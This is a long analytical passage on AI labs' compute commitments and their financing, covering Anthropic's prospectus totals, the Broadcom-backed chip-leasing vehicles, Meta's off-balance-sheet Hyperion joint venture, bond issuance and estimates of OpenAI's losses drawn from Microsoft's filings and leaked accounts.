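MarketWatch also reached a total of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that figure as a measure of fixed liabilities. Other totals from October used narrower definitions. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, quoted by Zvi, covers cloud agreements, so it appears to exclude the Broadcom equipment leases. NDTV Profit put existing commitments at more than $600 billion, consistent with the $657 billion of named contracts.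 It then added up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation, probably the same TPU capacity that Tom's Hardware counted as an estimate.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of other contracts to that TPU estimate, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. She wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on December 31, 2025. But Global Data Center Hub put Anthropic's minimum purchases on that day at $54.6 billion and its leases not yet commenced at about $50.2 billion. These total only about $105 billion, so the $417 billion probably includes contracts from 2026.

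By June 30 the minimum purchases had reached about $265.6 billion. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts probably explain nearly all of it, since their amounts in the September draft add up to $252.5 billion. Global Data Center Hub cautions that the prospectus's measures overlap, so adding the $321.4 billion of leases and the roughly $245 billion of minimum obligations that Anthropic took on after June, for a total of about $832 billion, could count some commitments twice. One possible reason for the overlap is that a cloud contract for dedicated servers can count as a lease under accounting rules, even if both companies call it a service.

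In November, Anthropic updated its prospectus with the missing total, $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). It amended the prospectus again on November 10, raising the total to $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $900.9 billion figure is the best one to use because Anthropic calculated it and it is the most recent.

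The new total is higher than $807 billion even though it leaves out items without fixed dollar commitments. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) lists those items separately at $150 billion to $175 billion, which is about what the TPU estimate and the AMD contract would come to together. Without those two, the contracts in the Tom's Hardware list add up to about $637 billion, so at least $264 billion of Anthropic's own total must come from other contracts. The amount is larger if Anthropic excluded the cancelable part of the SpaceX deals.

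Buildings and power probably account for much of that gap. Anthropic says its strategy is to secure data-center space early and commit to the chips later. Some of its power and data-center contracts run for 20 years, with prices that rise annually. They also pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, so even a firm commitment can cost more than the prospectus lists.

### Two figures for the Broadcom leases

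Reuters and Tom's Hardware put the Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion, while CNA and Forlini give $125.2 billion. Both figures seem to be right, because CNA describes the $125.2 billion as the commitment for one five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Tom's Hardware gives the higher figure for several leases.

The two figures, $161.2 billion and $125.2 billion, differ by $36 billion. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged roughly $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with support from Broadcom. Most likely, only the larger figure includes the rent on those chips. Anthropic states the rent excluding interest, so it should be close to the amount borrowed to buy the equipment.

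The delivery dates also fit. Some of the leased capacity came online in 2026, and the TPU capacity that Anthropic announced with Broadcom and Google in April begins in 2027. But no published source links the two figures, and the match could be a coincidence. $161.2 billion is the figure to use for the total of all Broadcom-related leases, because adding the two figures would count the larger lease twice.

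### From a total to a yearly range

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments covers about 19 years. Its commitments for the 12 months to September 2027 are $70.7 billion, about a third of the $220 billion Amazon expects to spend on capex in 2026. Comparing the full $900.9 billion with Amazon's one-year figure would make Anthropic's investment look four times as large as Amazon's. Even the one-year comparison is rough, because it compares a year's rent with a year's capex.

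Dividing $900.9 billion evenly over the whole period gives about $47 billion a year, which is too low for the near future and too high for the 2040s. Mint reports that about half of the money is due through 2030. If "about half" means 45% to 55%, the payments can be split into three periods:

| Period | Committed payments, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
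| October 2027–December 2030 | 335–425 | 103–131 |
| 2031–2045 | 405–495 | 27–33 |

This table excludes the estimated TPU capacity, which would add $31 billion to $38 billion a year if spread evenly over 2028 to 2031.

Tom's Hardware reached a similar figure by another method. It divided the value of each of five large contracts by its length, using the full monthly rate for SpaceX, and estimated an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceX accounts for about $37 billion of that, so the annual average would fall to about $66 billion if Anthropic cancelled the SpaceX contracts.

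The $70.7 billion is a reasonable starting point for estimating Anthropic's compute bill in the year to September 2027. It is well above the yearly rate of about $25 billion implied by the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, which was roughly $18.8 billion. The bill could be higher, because Anthropic buys extra capacity at short notice when demand exceeds what it has reserved. It could be lower if suppliers deliver late, as Microsoft's suppliers did in 2026.

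The steep fall after 2030 does not mean that Anthropic plans to use less computing. The Broadcom leases last five years and the SpaceX contracts end in 2029, while some building and power commitments continue into the 2040s. To keep those data centers full, Anthropic will need to sign new chip contracts that none of today's totals include.

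## Following the debt through bonds, loans and separate financing companies

Cloud companies and developers now borrow much of the money they spend on AI data centers. How much outsiders can learn from a debt depends mainly on where the lender expects repayment to come from. Investors who lend to Amazon rely on the whole company to repay them, so they need few details about any one data center. If a loan is instead backed by one building or one batch of chips, lenders want to know who will rent it, when the rental starts and how long it lasts, and some of that information usually becomes public.

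| Type of borrowing | What outsiders can usually learn | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate bond | Borrower, amount, interest rate, repayment date | What the borrower buys with the money |
| Loan against one data center | Site, power capacity, tenant, length of the lease | Full loan terms, equipment inside the building |
| Loan against chips | Type of chip, tenant, length of the lease | Number and price of the chips, full loan terms |

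### Corporate bonds

The five largest hyperscalers sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites these figures from Bank of America. Bloomberg counted $108 billion for 2025 and nearly $220 billion for 2026 up to mid-August. The data firm LSEG's figure for 2026 is much higher, at over $370.7 billion by November 4, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*.

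| Period | Hyperscaler bond sales, $ billion | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024, yearly average | About 28 | Bank of America |
| 2025 | 121 | Bank of America |
| 2025 | 108 | Bloomberg |
| January to mid-August 2026 | Nearly 220 | Bloomberg |
| January to November 4, 2026 | Over 370.7 | LSEG |

It is safer to measure growth with figures from a single source, because LSEG probably counts bonds that Bloomberg leaves out, perhaps some in other currencies. LSEG's November figure is $150 billion higher than Bloomberg's figure from less than three months earlier, in August. But the biggest technology groups stayed out of the US bond market for most of that time, according to *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (2026), an article on the Greek business site newmoney. Microsoft then sold $25 billion, its first US bonds since 2017, Oracle sold $10 billion, and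 Meta was considering a sale of at least $20 billion, for a total of about $55 billion. On Bloomberg's count, the companies sold twice as much in the first seven and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Bond sales are also a poor measure of spending on data centers. The five companies' latest capex forecasts for 2026 add up to roughly $820 billion, and LSEG's bond total is about 45% of that, but Goldman Sachs estimates that bonds are paying for only about 35% of capex. The gap could arise because companies also use bond money to repay old debt or keep it as cash, though Goldman may also be counting fewer bonds.

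Repayment dates don't help identify what a company bought with the money it borrowed. Meta sold $30 billion of notes in November 2025, due between 2030 and 2065, according to InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, a software-generated analysis of Meta's annual report. Meta will replace its servers several times before it repays the last of those notes.

Rising borrowing costs can be an early sign that lenders are becoming reluctant to fund more expansion. The extra interest that investors demanded on highly rated US technology bonds, compared with government bonds, rose from 0.76 percentage points at the end of 2025 to 1.08 by early November 2026. Insuring $100 million of Oracle's debt against default cost a record $3.25 million a year in October. Oracle sold about $9.9 billion of shares alongside its November bonds, so it was no longer relying on lenders alone.

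### Loans for a single site

Epoch AI found that developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic. At each site, a company created for the project borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company. Fluidstack supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and the project company uses Fluidstack's rent to repay the lenders. The last column of the table shows the debt divided by the power available to computing equipment.

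| Site | Developer | Capacity, megawatts | Debt, $ billion | Debt per megawatt, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.20 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.73 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.30 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.70 | 13.3 |
| All five | | 1,428 | 15.18 | 10.6 |

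Debt per megawatt is over 50% higher at River Bend and Meridian Arc than at the other three sites. Construction may cost more there, or the developers may be putting in less of their own money. Debt is therefore a minimum estimate of a site's cost, and megawatts are a better guide to how much computing the site can support.

The Lake Mariner loan shows how lenders protect themselves. TeraWulf has promised to pay for completing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice by five years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Even with this support, the loan costs 7.75% a year, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of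 construction delays.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion is the Louisiana campus that Meta moved into a joint venture with Blue Owl in October 2025. Meta plans to equip it initially with 2 gigawatts of AI computing. The joint venture is a financing vehicle, a separate company set up to own and borrow against particular assets. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2025). The funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed the land and unfinished buildings and received about $3 billion from the venture.

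The two owners agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. The total does not include servers, which Meta will presumably buy itself and report as capex.

The Blue Owl funds raised money through a company called Beignet Investor, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a financial magazine. The investment firm PIMCO and other investors bought the bonds privately. The bond total is close to the full development cost, but the funds' 80% share of that cost is only $21.6 billion. Interest due before Meta starts paying rent probably explains part of the difference.

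Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. The first four years' rent totals about $12.31 billion, or $3.1 billion a year, according to Meta's quarterly report for January to March 2026. That total is less than half of what the bondholders lent. To get their money back, they need Meta to renew, the venture to find another tenant or buyer, or Meta to pay under its guarantee.

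Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the owner if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum when a lease ends. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, and the agreed sum starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. For example, if Meta leaves a building when its agreed sum is $3 billion and it is worth only $2 billion, Meta owes $1 billion, provided certain other conditions are met. Meta does not consider a payment probable, so it has recorded no liability for the guarantee.

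### Why the venture is missing from Meta's accounts

Whether Meta must include the venture in its accounts depends on more than its 20% stake. The venture is a variable interest entity, a company that its participants control through contracts more than votes. Under US rules, a participant must consolidate such an entity, adding its assets and debts to its own, if it meets two conditions. As Cape Fear Advisors summarize them in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, the participant must direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance, and it must bear the entity's losses or have a right to its benefits. Participants that don't meet both conditions only describe their interests in the notes.

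Meta bears much of the venture's risk through its rent and its guarantee, so its case for leaving the venture out depends on the first part of the test. It concluded that the most important activity is remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, and that it does not control those decisions. But Meta manages construction and the finished property, and it will be the first tenant of the entire campus. If it had judged that building and running the campus mattered most, leaving the venture out would have been much harder.

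The short leases probably help Meta's argument. Meta can leave after four years, so the venture's success may depend on finding another tenant for the campus, which would have mattered less if Meta had committed to 20 years.

Consolidation would have added $27.3 billion of bonds to the $58.74 billion of long-term debt that Meta reported at the end of 2025, an increase of 46%. Meta would also have continued to report the construction costs as capex.

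EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the company's conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter. Auditors use this label for material parts of the accounts that required especially challenging judgment, not to object to the accounts. IFR argues that the label marks a borderline decision and that another auditor could reach a different conclusion about a similar venture. If so, two companies could build almost identical campuses and report very different capex.

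Meta must also disclose the most it could lose on the venture, which was $45.95 billion at the end of 2025. In the breakdown below, the figure for future contributions is what remains of that total after subtracting the other three items.

| Part of Meta's maximum loss | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Value of its investment so far | 1.83 |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 |
| Residual value guarantee | About 28 |
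| Future contributions to construction | About 3.8 |
| Total | 45.95 |

The last item is close to what the joint venture agreement implies. Meta's 20% share of $27 billion is $5.4 billion, so if the $1.83 billion is what it had already contributed, it had about $3.6 billion left to contribute. The total is an upper limit because Meta would have to stay for four years to pay all the initial rent, and by then the guaranteed sum should have fallen. The $27 billion cost is the right figure for estimating investment in the campus.

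The notes can also be used to make a rough estimate of construction spending. The value of Meta's stake rose from $1.83 billion to $2.37 billion between December 2025 and March 2026. If the whole $540 million increase came from Meta's 20% share of construction payments, the venture spent about $2.7 billion in those three months. Profits, losses and the timing of contributions can also change the stake's value, so an estimate from a single quarter could be well off.

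### Whether Meta was hiding its spending

Paul Kedrosky, a partner at the venture capital firm SK Ventures, accused technology companies of using separate financing companies to hide spending from the market. He said they did not want credit rating agencies to look at it, according to Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said outside financing could support large projects while leaving Meta flexible if its infrastructure needs changed.

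The notes to Meta's financial statements list its stake in Hyperion, the rent, the guarantee and the maximum loss. The deal also did not keep S&P from examining Meta's spending. S&P rated the Hyperion bonds, and in autumn 2026 it warned that it might downgrade Meta within two years because of the company's AI capex.

In February 2026 Moody's, which did not rate the bonds, criticized "limitations" in hyperscalers' disclosures and referred to the Hyperion deal. It said the companies' reports might not show the full extent of their liabilities. Comparing companies only by capex and reported debt will miss most of Hyperion's cost.

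The contract partly supports Meta's flexibility argument. Leases for such large data centers usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow, but Meta can leave after four. But the guarantee removes much of that flexibility. Meta is most likely to want to leave if demand for AI computing collapses, when the campus would be worth least and Meta's payment under the guarantee would be largest.

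IFR notes that Meta paid more to borrow this way than it would have paid on its own bonds, even though it had little need to keep its reported debt low. The Hyperion bonds rose about 10% when trading began, which suggests Meta could have offered investors a lower return. The higher borrowing cost doesn't show whether Meta paid extra for flexibility, for lower reported debt or for both.

### The company that leases chips to Anthropic

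Apollo and Blackstone funded a financing vehicle, AI XPV Platform, to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Outsiders had to piece the deal together from several companies' documents because no single document described all of it.

Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, gave an early clue. In December 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPU racks and then another $11 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. Broadcom said in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed in April, that it expected Anthropic to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity if Anthropic's business continued to succeed. Broadcom mentioned discussions with financial partners but did not name them.

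In June, Apollo (2026) announced the vehicle jointly with Broadcom and Blackstone. The first deal was worth $35 billion and covered more than 1 gigawatt. Apollo named Anthropic as the user in a separate release. But Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, pointed out that Broadcom's role was not spelled out in the joint announcement.

Broadcom disclosed that role in its June quarterly report, where it said it could have to pay up to $29 billion under its guarantee. In the note on the guarantee, it called Anthropic "a customer" and Apollo "an investor partner". Cape Fear Advisors identified Anthropic by matching the five-year leases and Broadcom-designed racks to the public announcements. The press releases did not mention the guarantee, so a reader needed both sources to connect it to Anthropic.

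Anthropic's rent repays the vehicle's lenders, who can claim the racks if it stops paying. Epoch AI describes three groups of lenders:

| Group | Loan, $ billion | Interest rate | Does Broadcom support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

Shareholders put in about $0.8 billion more, which they would lose before any lender lost money. This brings the total to $35.3 billion, in line with the announced $35 billion.

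If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The vehicle uses the proceeds to repay groups A1 and A2 first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to the limit on its support. Group B depends on Anthropic's rent and whatever remains from the sale, so it charges 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Epoch AI treats that difference as the most Broadcom's support could be worth to A2, because A2 is also repaid before B.

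Broadcom's $29 billion maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of loans it supports, possibly because Anthropic will start repaying some loans before the lenders have paid out all the money. The lenders are releasing it in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with about $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027. An analyst who counted the full $35 billion as AI investment in June 2026 would have counted part of it more than a year early.

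The loan terms also allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's rent. At an average interest rate of 6%, repaying $34.5 billion over five years would take equal yearly installments of about $8.2 billion. The rent could be lower if the lenders expect a sale of the racks to repay part of the debt, and higher if it includes a profit for the vehicle's owners.

Anthropic's balance sheet at the end of June shows little sign of the vehicle's debt. Its $6.2 billion of current debt consisted of convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The lenders may have released little money by then. Even if Anthropic never consolidates the vehicle, it must record a lease liability as it receives the racks.

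That liability should reflect much of the equipment's cost, because a five-year lease covers much of the chips' useful life. When Meta's Hyperion leases begin in 2029, however, the company may record only four years of rent on buildings that will last for decades, unless it is reasonably certain to renew. Meta's liability could therefore remain far below the cost of the campus even after the company moves in.

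The two deals show roughly how a data center's cost divides between equipment and buildings. The Anthropic vehicle is paying up to about $35 billion per gigawatt for chips and related systems. Hyperion's buildings, power and cooling cost about $13.5 billion per gigawatt if its first 2 gigawatts use the full $27 billion. Equipping those 2 gigawatts at the TPU price would cost up to $70 billion. Meta may pay a different price for its servers, and the companies may measure gigawatts differently, but most of Hyperion's total cost will probably appear in Meta's capex.

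### Larger vehicles later in 2026

On October 26, 2026, Broadcom and its partners announced a second vehicle, with $63 billion of financing, to lease equipment to Anthropic. The vehicle will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment, with deliveries expected to start in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans, which total about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the financing. Blackstone is providing loans that rank below them.

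Under this deal, if Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion, bringing the total recovered to $29 billion. That would fully repay the senior lenders if they still held 69% of the debt, and the $11 billion loss would fall on those ranking below them.

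Broadcom's maximum payment under the second deal is about $43 billion. Together with the $29 billion from the first deal, it could have up to $72 billion at risk from one customer, although the two exposures may not peak at the same time. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies. But it warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short period, and the first two came less than five months apart.

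The equipment's resale value matters more in these deals than in Hyperion because chips lose value much faster than buildings. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said TPUs would be harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips, since fewer companies use them. Cape Fear Advisors found no figure for the TPUs' resale value in the companies' filings. Outsiders can calculate Broadcom's maximum loss, but without that figure they can't calculate its likely loss after a default.

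Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, which Anthropic can use for some of its lease payments. The notes might help Anthropic through a temporary cash shortage, but it could make only limited use of them if a default made its remaining rent due early, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

The October financing probably pays for part of the equipment in the $125.2 billion TPU lease that Anthropic had already disclosed. Both involve Broadcom chips and deliveries from 2027, and the companies described the financing as part of an existing compute agreement. So the $63 billion is more likely to fund capacity that Anthropic had already promised to rent than additional capacity.

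In March 2026, Meta approved a plan for another joint project. It would contribute $1.48 billion of data-center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to a third party within a year so the two could develop data centers together. These assets were only the starting contribution, so the finished project could cost many times as much.

### How to find a financing vehicle

These checks work best together, because one document may give the amount while another identifies the tenant.

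1. Search the likely tenant's notes for "variable interest entity", "primary beneficiary" and "maximum exposure to loss". Compare the maximum loss with the value of the company's investment. For Hyperion the maximum loss was 25 times the investment, because it included rent and a guarantee. For Meta's other unconsolidated entities the two were equal. Many matches will have nothing to do with AI. Hudson Labs' *Off Balance Sheet Special Purpose Vehicles at Meta, Micron and Others* lists similar notes about railroad equipment, low-income housing and vehicle fleets.

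2. Look for data-center assets that a company has classified as held for sale. Meta put Hyperion's land and construction in this category before transferring them to the joint venture. It did the same with the $1.48 billion of assets in March 2026, so this note can reveal a vehicle before it exists.

3. Read suppliers' notes on guarantees and on events after the end of the quarter. A guarantor must disclose the most it could pay, before subtracting anything it might recover from selling the assets. If it does not name the customer, match the amount, equipment, dates and length of the lease with press releases from the same months.

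4. Search all companies' filings for the lab's name and for any name of the vehicle. Cape Fear Advisors found 999 filings that mentioned Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them by Anthropic itself. Most were fund documents. A search like this also misses filings that hide the customer's identity, such as CoreWeave's references to "Customer A". Vehicles can have several names as well. The Business Times calls Anthropic's first chip deal "Big Sky", while Broadcom and Apollo call the vehicle AI XPV Platform.

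5. Read rating reports to find out whose promise the lenders rely on. Most of the first Anthropic vehicle's debt received an investment-grade rating with Broadcom's support. The wording of an announcement can also point to an unnamed guarantor. When TeraWulf announced Anthropic's Kentucky lease, it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support about $19 billion of payments but did not say whose. Check who did not rate the debt, too, since an agency without a role in the deal may be more openly critical, as Moody's was about Hyperion.

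6. Check who bought the debt. Lenders sold about half of the first Anthropic vehicle's debt to institutional investors, while Apollo-managed businesses and co-investors took the rest, according to Private Equity Wire. Apollo's insurer, Athene, groups investments by type in its public accounts, but its filings with insurance regulators list individual holdings. Registered funds also publish lists. One fund reported an indirect stake in Anthropic under the name of the company that held it, Magnitude ANC III, LLC, which a reader could then use as a new search term.

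7. Search local property records for the site. In the United States, county or parish offices record deeds and mortgages, which can identify the legal owner and the lender. Building permits can show when construction began and who applied. Chips have no deed, but lenders often register their claims on equipment with a state office, under the legal name of the company that borrowed the money.

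## Estimating spending at labs that publish no accounts

OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing until the first half of 2027, according to Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026). Until it publishes accounts, outsiders must estimate its spending from funding rounds, reported losses, other companies' filings and leaked documents. Analysts used the same kinds of evidence for Anthropic until its prospectus came out in October 2026, and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, until SpaceX absorbed it and then listed in June. Readers can now compare some of those estimates with official figures.

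### Funding rounds

The headline figure for a funding round is the amount investors have promised, and the lab may receive it over several years. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, with only $5 billion due upfront, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026). It had paid $11.6 billion three months earlier. An investor's accounts can be more useful than a lab's announcement because they may separate what the investor has paid from what it still owes.

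Later installments can depend on conditions. Suppose a chip maker promises a lab $10 billion and pays $2 billion at signing and another $2 billion each time the lab installs a batch of its chips. If the lab installs one batch in the first year, it receives $4 billion that year, and some of that goes back to the chip maker.

When Amazon invested in Anthropic in April, Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Money can return to an investor quickly under such arrangements. OpenAI incurred $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025 alone, more than Microsoft had ever promised to invest in it. A lab is more likely to spend an investment on compute when the deal is tied to the investor's cloud or chips, but the size of the investment doesn't show how much compute the lab will buy or when.

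Some rounds also shrink before they close. OpenAI began its latest round in September 2026 hoping for $30 billion, then lowered its goal to about $20 billion. Xataka reports that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November, and *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) later put the total at about $15 billion. An analyst who used the original goal would have estimated twice the amount OpenAI had raised.

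A lab may not have spent even the money it has received. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, but it still held most of that money, so the total raised is far too high as an estimate of its spending. Subtracting what it still held leaves $9.4 billion, which is too low because customers' payments also covered much of its costs. Anthropic spent about $16.3 billion on compute and infrastructure alone in the 18 months to June 2026, according to figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

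For OpenAI, the same subtraction gives a loose upper limit on the cash it has used. OpenAI started 2026 with at most about $40 billion, closed a $122 billion funding round in March and had more than $100 billion left at the end of September. It therefore used no more than about $62 billion in those nine months, not counting any money it borrowed. The limit would be lower if some of the March investors had not yet paid in full. OpenAI's forecast of its cash use for the whole year is $45 billion.

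### Net losses

Labs often raise money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a lab worth $100 billion and can exchange the note for 1% of the company. If the lab's value triples, the note is worth about $3 billion. The lab then records a $2 billion loss without spending any money.

Anthropic's charges for changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments were $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Together, these charges make up about 85% of the $132.9 billion Anthropic had lost since its founding, a total Zvi takes from the prospectus.

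| Anthropic, $ billion | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 13 | 80.7 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Revenue | 1.2 | 16.3 |
| Operating costs (revenue plus operating loss) | 3.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.3 | 9.0 |

Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled over the year, while its net loss rose sixfold and its operating loss fell by two-thirds. The operating loss, unlike the net loss, excludes the charges on convertible notes, but it shrinks when revenue grows faster than costs. Adding revenue to the operating loss gives total operating costs, which are a much better starting point for estimating compute spending. Compute and infrastructure made up a little over half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026.

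### Filings by suppliers and investors

A counterparty filing is a published report by a lab's supplier, customer, lender or investor that contains information about the lab. For example, SpaceX's prospectus, made public on May 20, 2026, five months before Anthropic's own, names Anthropic as a customer paying $1.25 billion a month. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, which also mentions a lower fee in May and June. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

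In May, a reader could multiply the monthly fee in the SpaceX filing by six to find that Anthropic would owe SpaceX $7.5 billion for July to December. That is slightly more than the $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure from all suppliers in 2025. The filing was therefore an early sign of a very large increase, though it covered only one supplier. For July to September, the fee would have been $3.75 billion, about 38% of the roughly $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those months.

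Between May and October, Anthropic and SpaceX signed or amended several agreements that are expected to raise the monthly fee to $3.1 billion from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An estimate of December's fee based on the May filing would be 60% too low.

The price also doesn't show how the lab uses the capacity. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use SpaceX's Colossus data center for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Treating the whole contract as training investment would have been a large mistake, and an analyst could not have caught it from SpaceX's filing alone.

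### Working back from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses

An investor that has significant influence over a company without controlling it usually applies the equity method, which means adding its share of the company's profit or loss to its own results. If an investor owns 25% of a lab and records a $1 billion loss on it, the lab lost about $4 billion. Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI this way, so outsiders could estimate OpenAI's loss for July to September 2025 from Microsoft's reports.

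The calculation uses Microsoft's charge before tax. In its report for December 2025, Microsoft gave its net gains from OpenAI as $5.9 billion over six months and $10.0 billion over the last three. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a loss of $4.1 billion for July to September. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that the unusually large charge came entirely from its share of OpenAI's losses, not from the two companies' new agreement, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*.

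The estimate also depends on Microsoft's ownership share during those months. Bernstein analyst Firoz Valliji used 32.5%, according to Deep News' *Microsoft's Financial Report Suggests OpenAI May Have Incurred $12 Billion Loss*. Dividing $4.1 billion by 32.5% gives an OpenAI loss of $12.6 billion. Microsoft's December report gives a share of about 27%, but that is after OpenAI's October restructuring reduced Microsoft's stake. The report therefore supports using a higher share for the earlier quarter, though it does not state the figure.

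Another widely repeated estimate, $11.5 billion, appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. It matches $3.1 billion divided by 27%. The $3.1 billion is the amount by which OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income, so it is an after-tax figure. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these two inputs.

| Microsoft's charge | OpenAI's loss with a 27% share, $ billion | OpenAI's loss with a 32.5% share, $ billion |
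|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | 15.2 | 12.6 |

The $11.5 billion estimate is close to $12.6 billion only because its two errors partly cancel. Using the after-tax charge understates the loss, and using the later ownership share overstates it.

The $12.6 billion figure is itself uncertain. Microsoft says it may record results from such investments up to three months late, so some of the loss could belong to an earlier quarter. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses may also differ from its ownership share, because it calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value and records the change in that amount. Suppose an investor owns 27% of a lab and has first claim on $5 billion of its assets. The investor bears 27% of any further loss while the lab's net assets are above $5 billion, but all of it once they fall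 below that level. Dividing the investor's recorded loss by 27% would then give almost four times the lab's actual loss.

The estimate, $12.6 billion for one quarter, is also of a net loss. OpenAI's operating loss for all of 2025 was $20.9 billion, an average of $5.2 billion a quarter, so the estimate probably includes large changes in the value of investors' convertible interests. It therefore can't be a measure of what OpenAI spent.

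The method stopped working soon afterward. In October to December 2025, Microsoft recorded its $10.0 billion gain mainly because the restructuring diluted its stake. Dividing that gain by 27% would imply a $37 billion profit at OpenAI. In January to March 2026, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by only $14 million, which would imply that OpenAI lost well under $100 million, when it was actually losing billions. A gain from OpenAI's $122 billion funding round may have offset Microsoft's share of the losses, or the book-value formula may have assigned most of them to other owners.

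### OpenAI's leaked accounts

On June 15, 2026, Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI declined to comment, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Total costs and expenses | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
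| Loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants | – | 41.55 |
| Net loss before subtracting other owners' share | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

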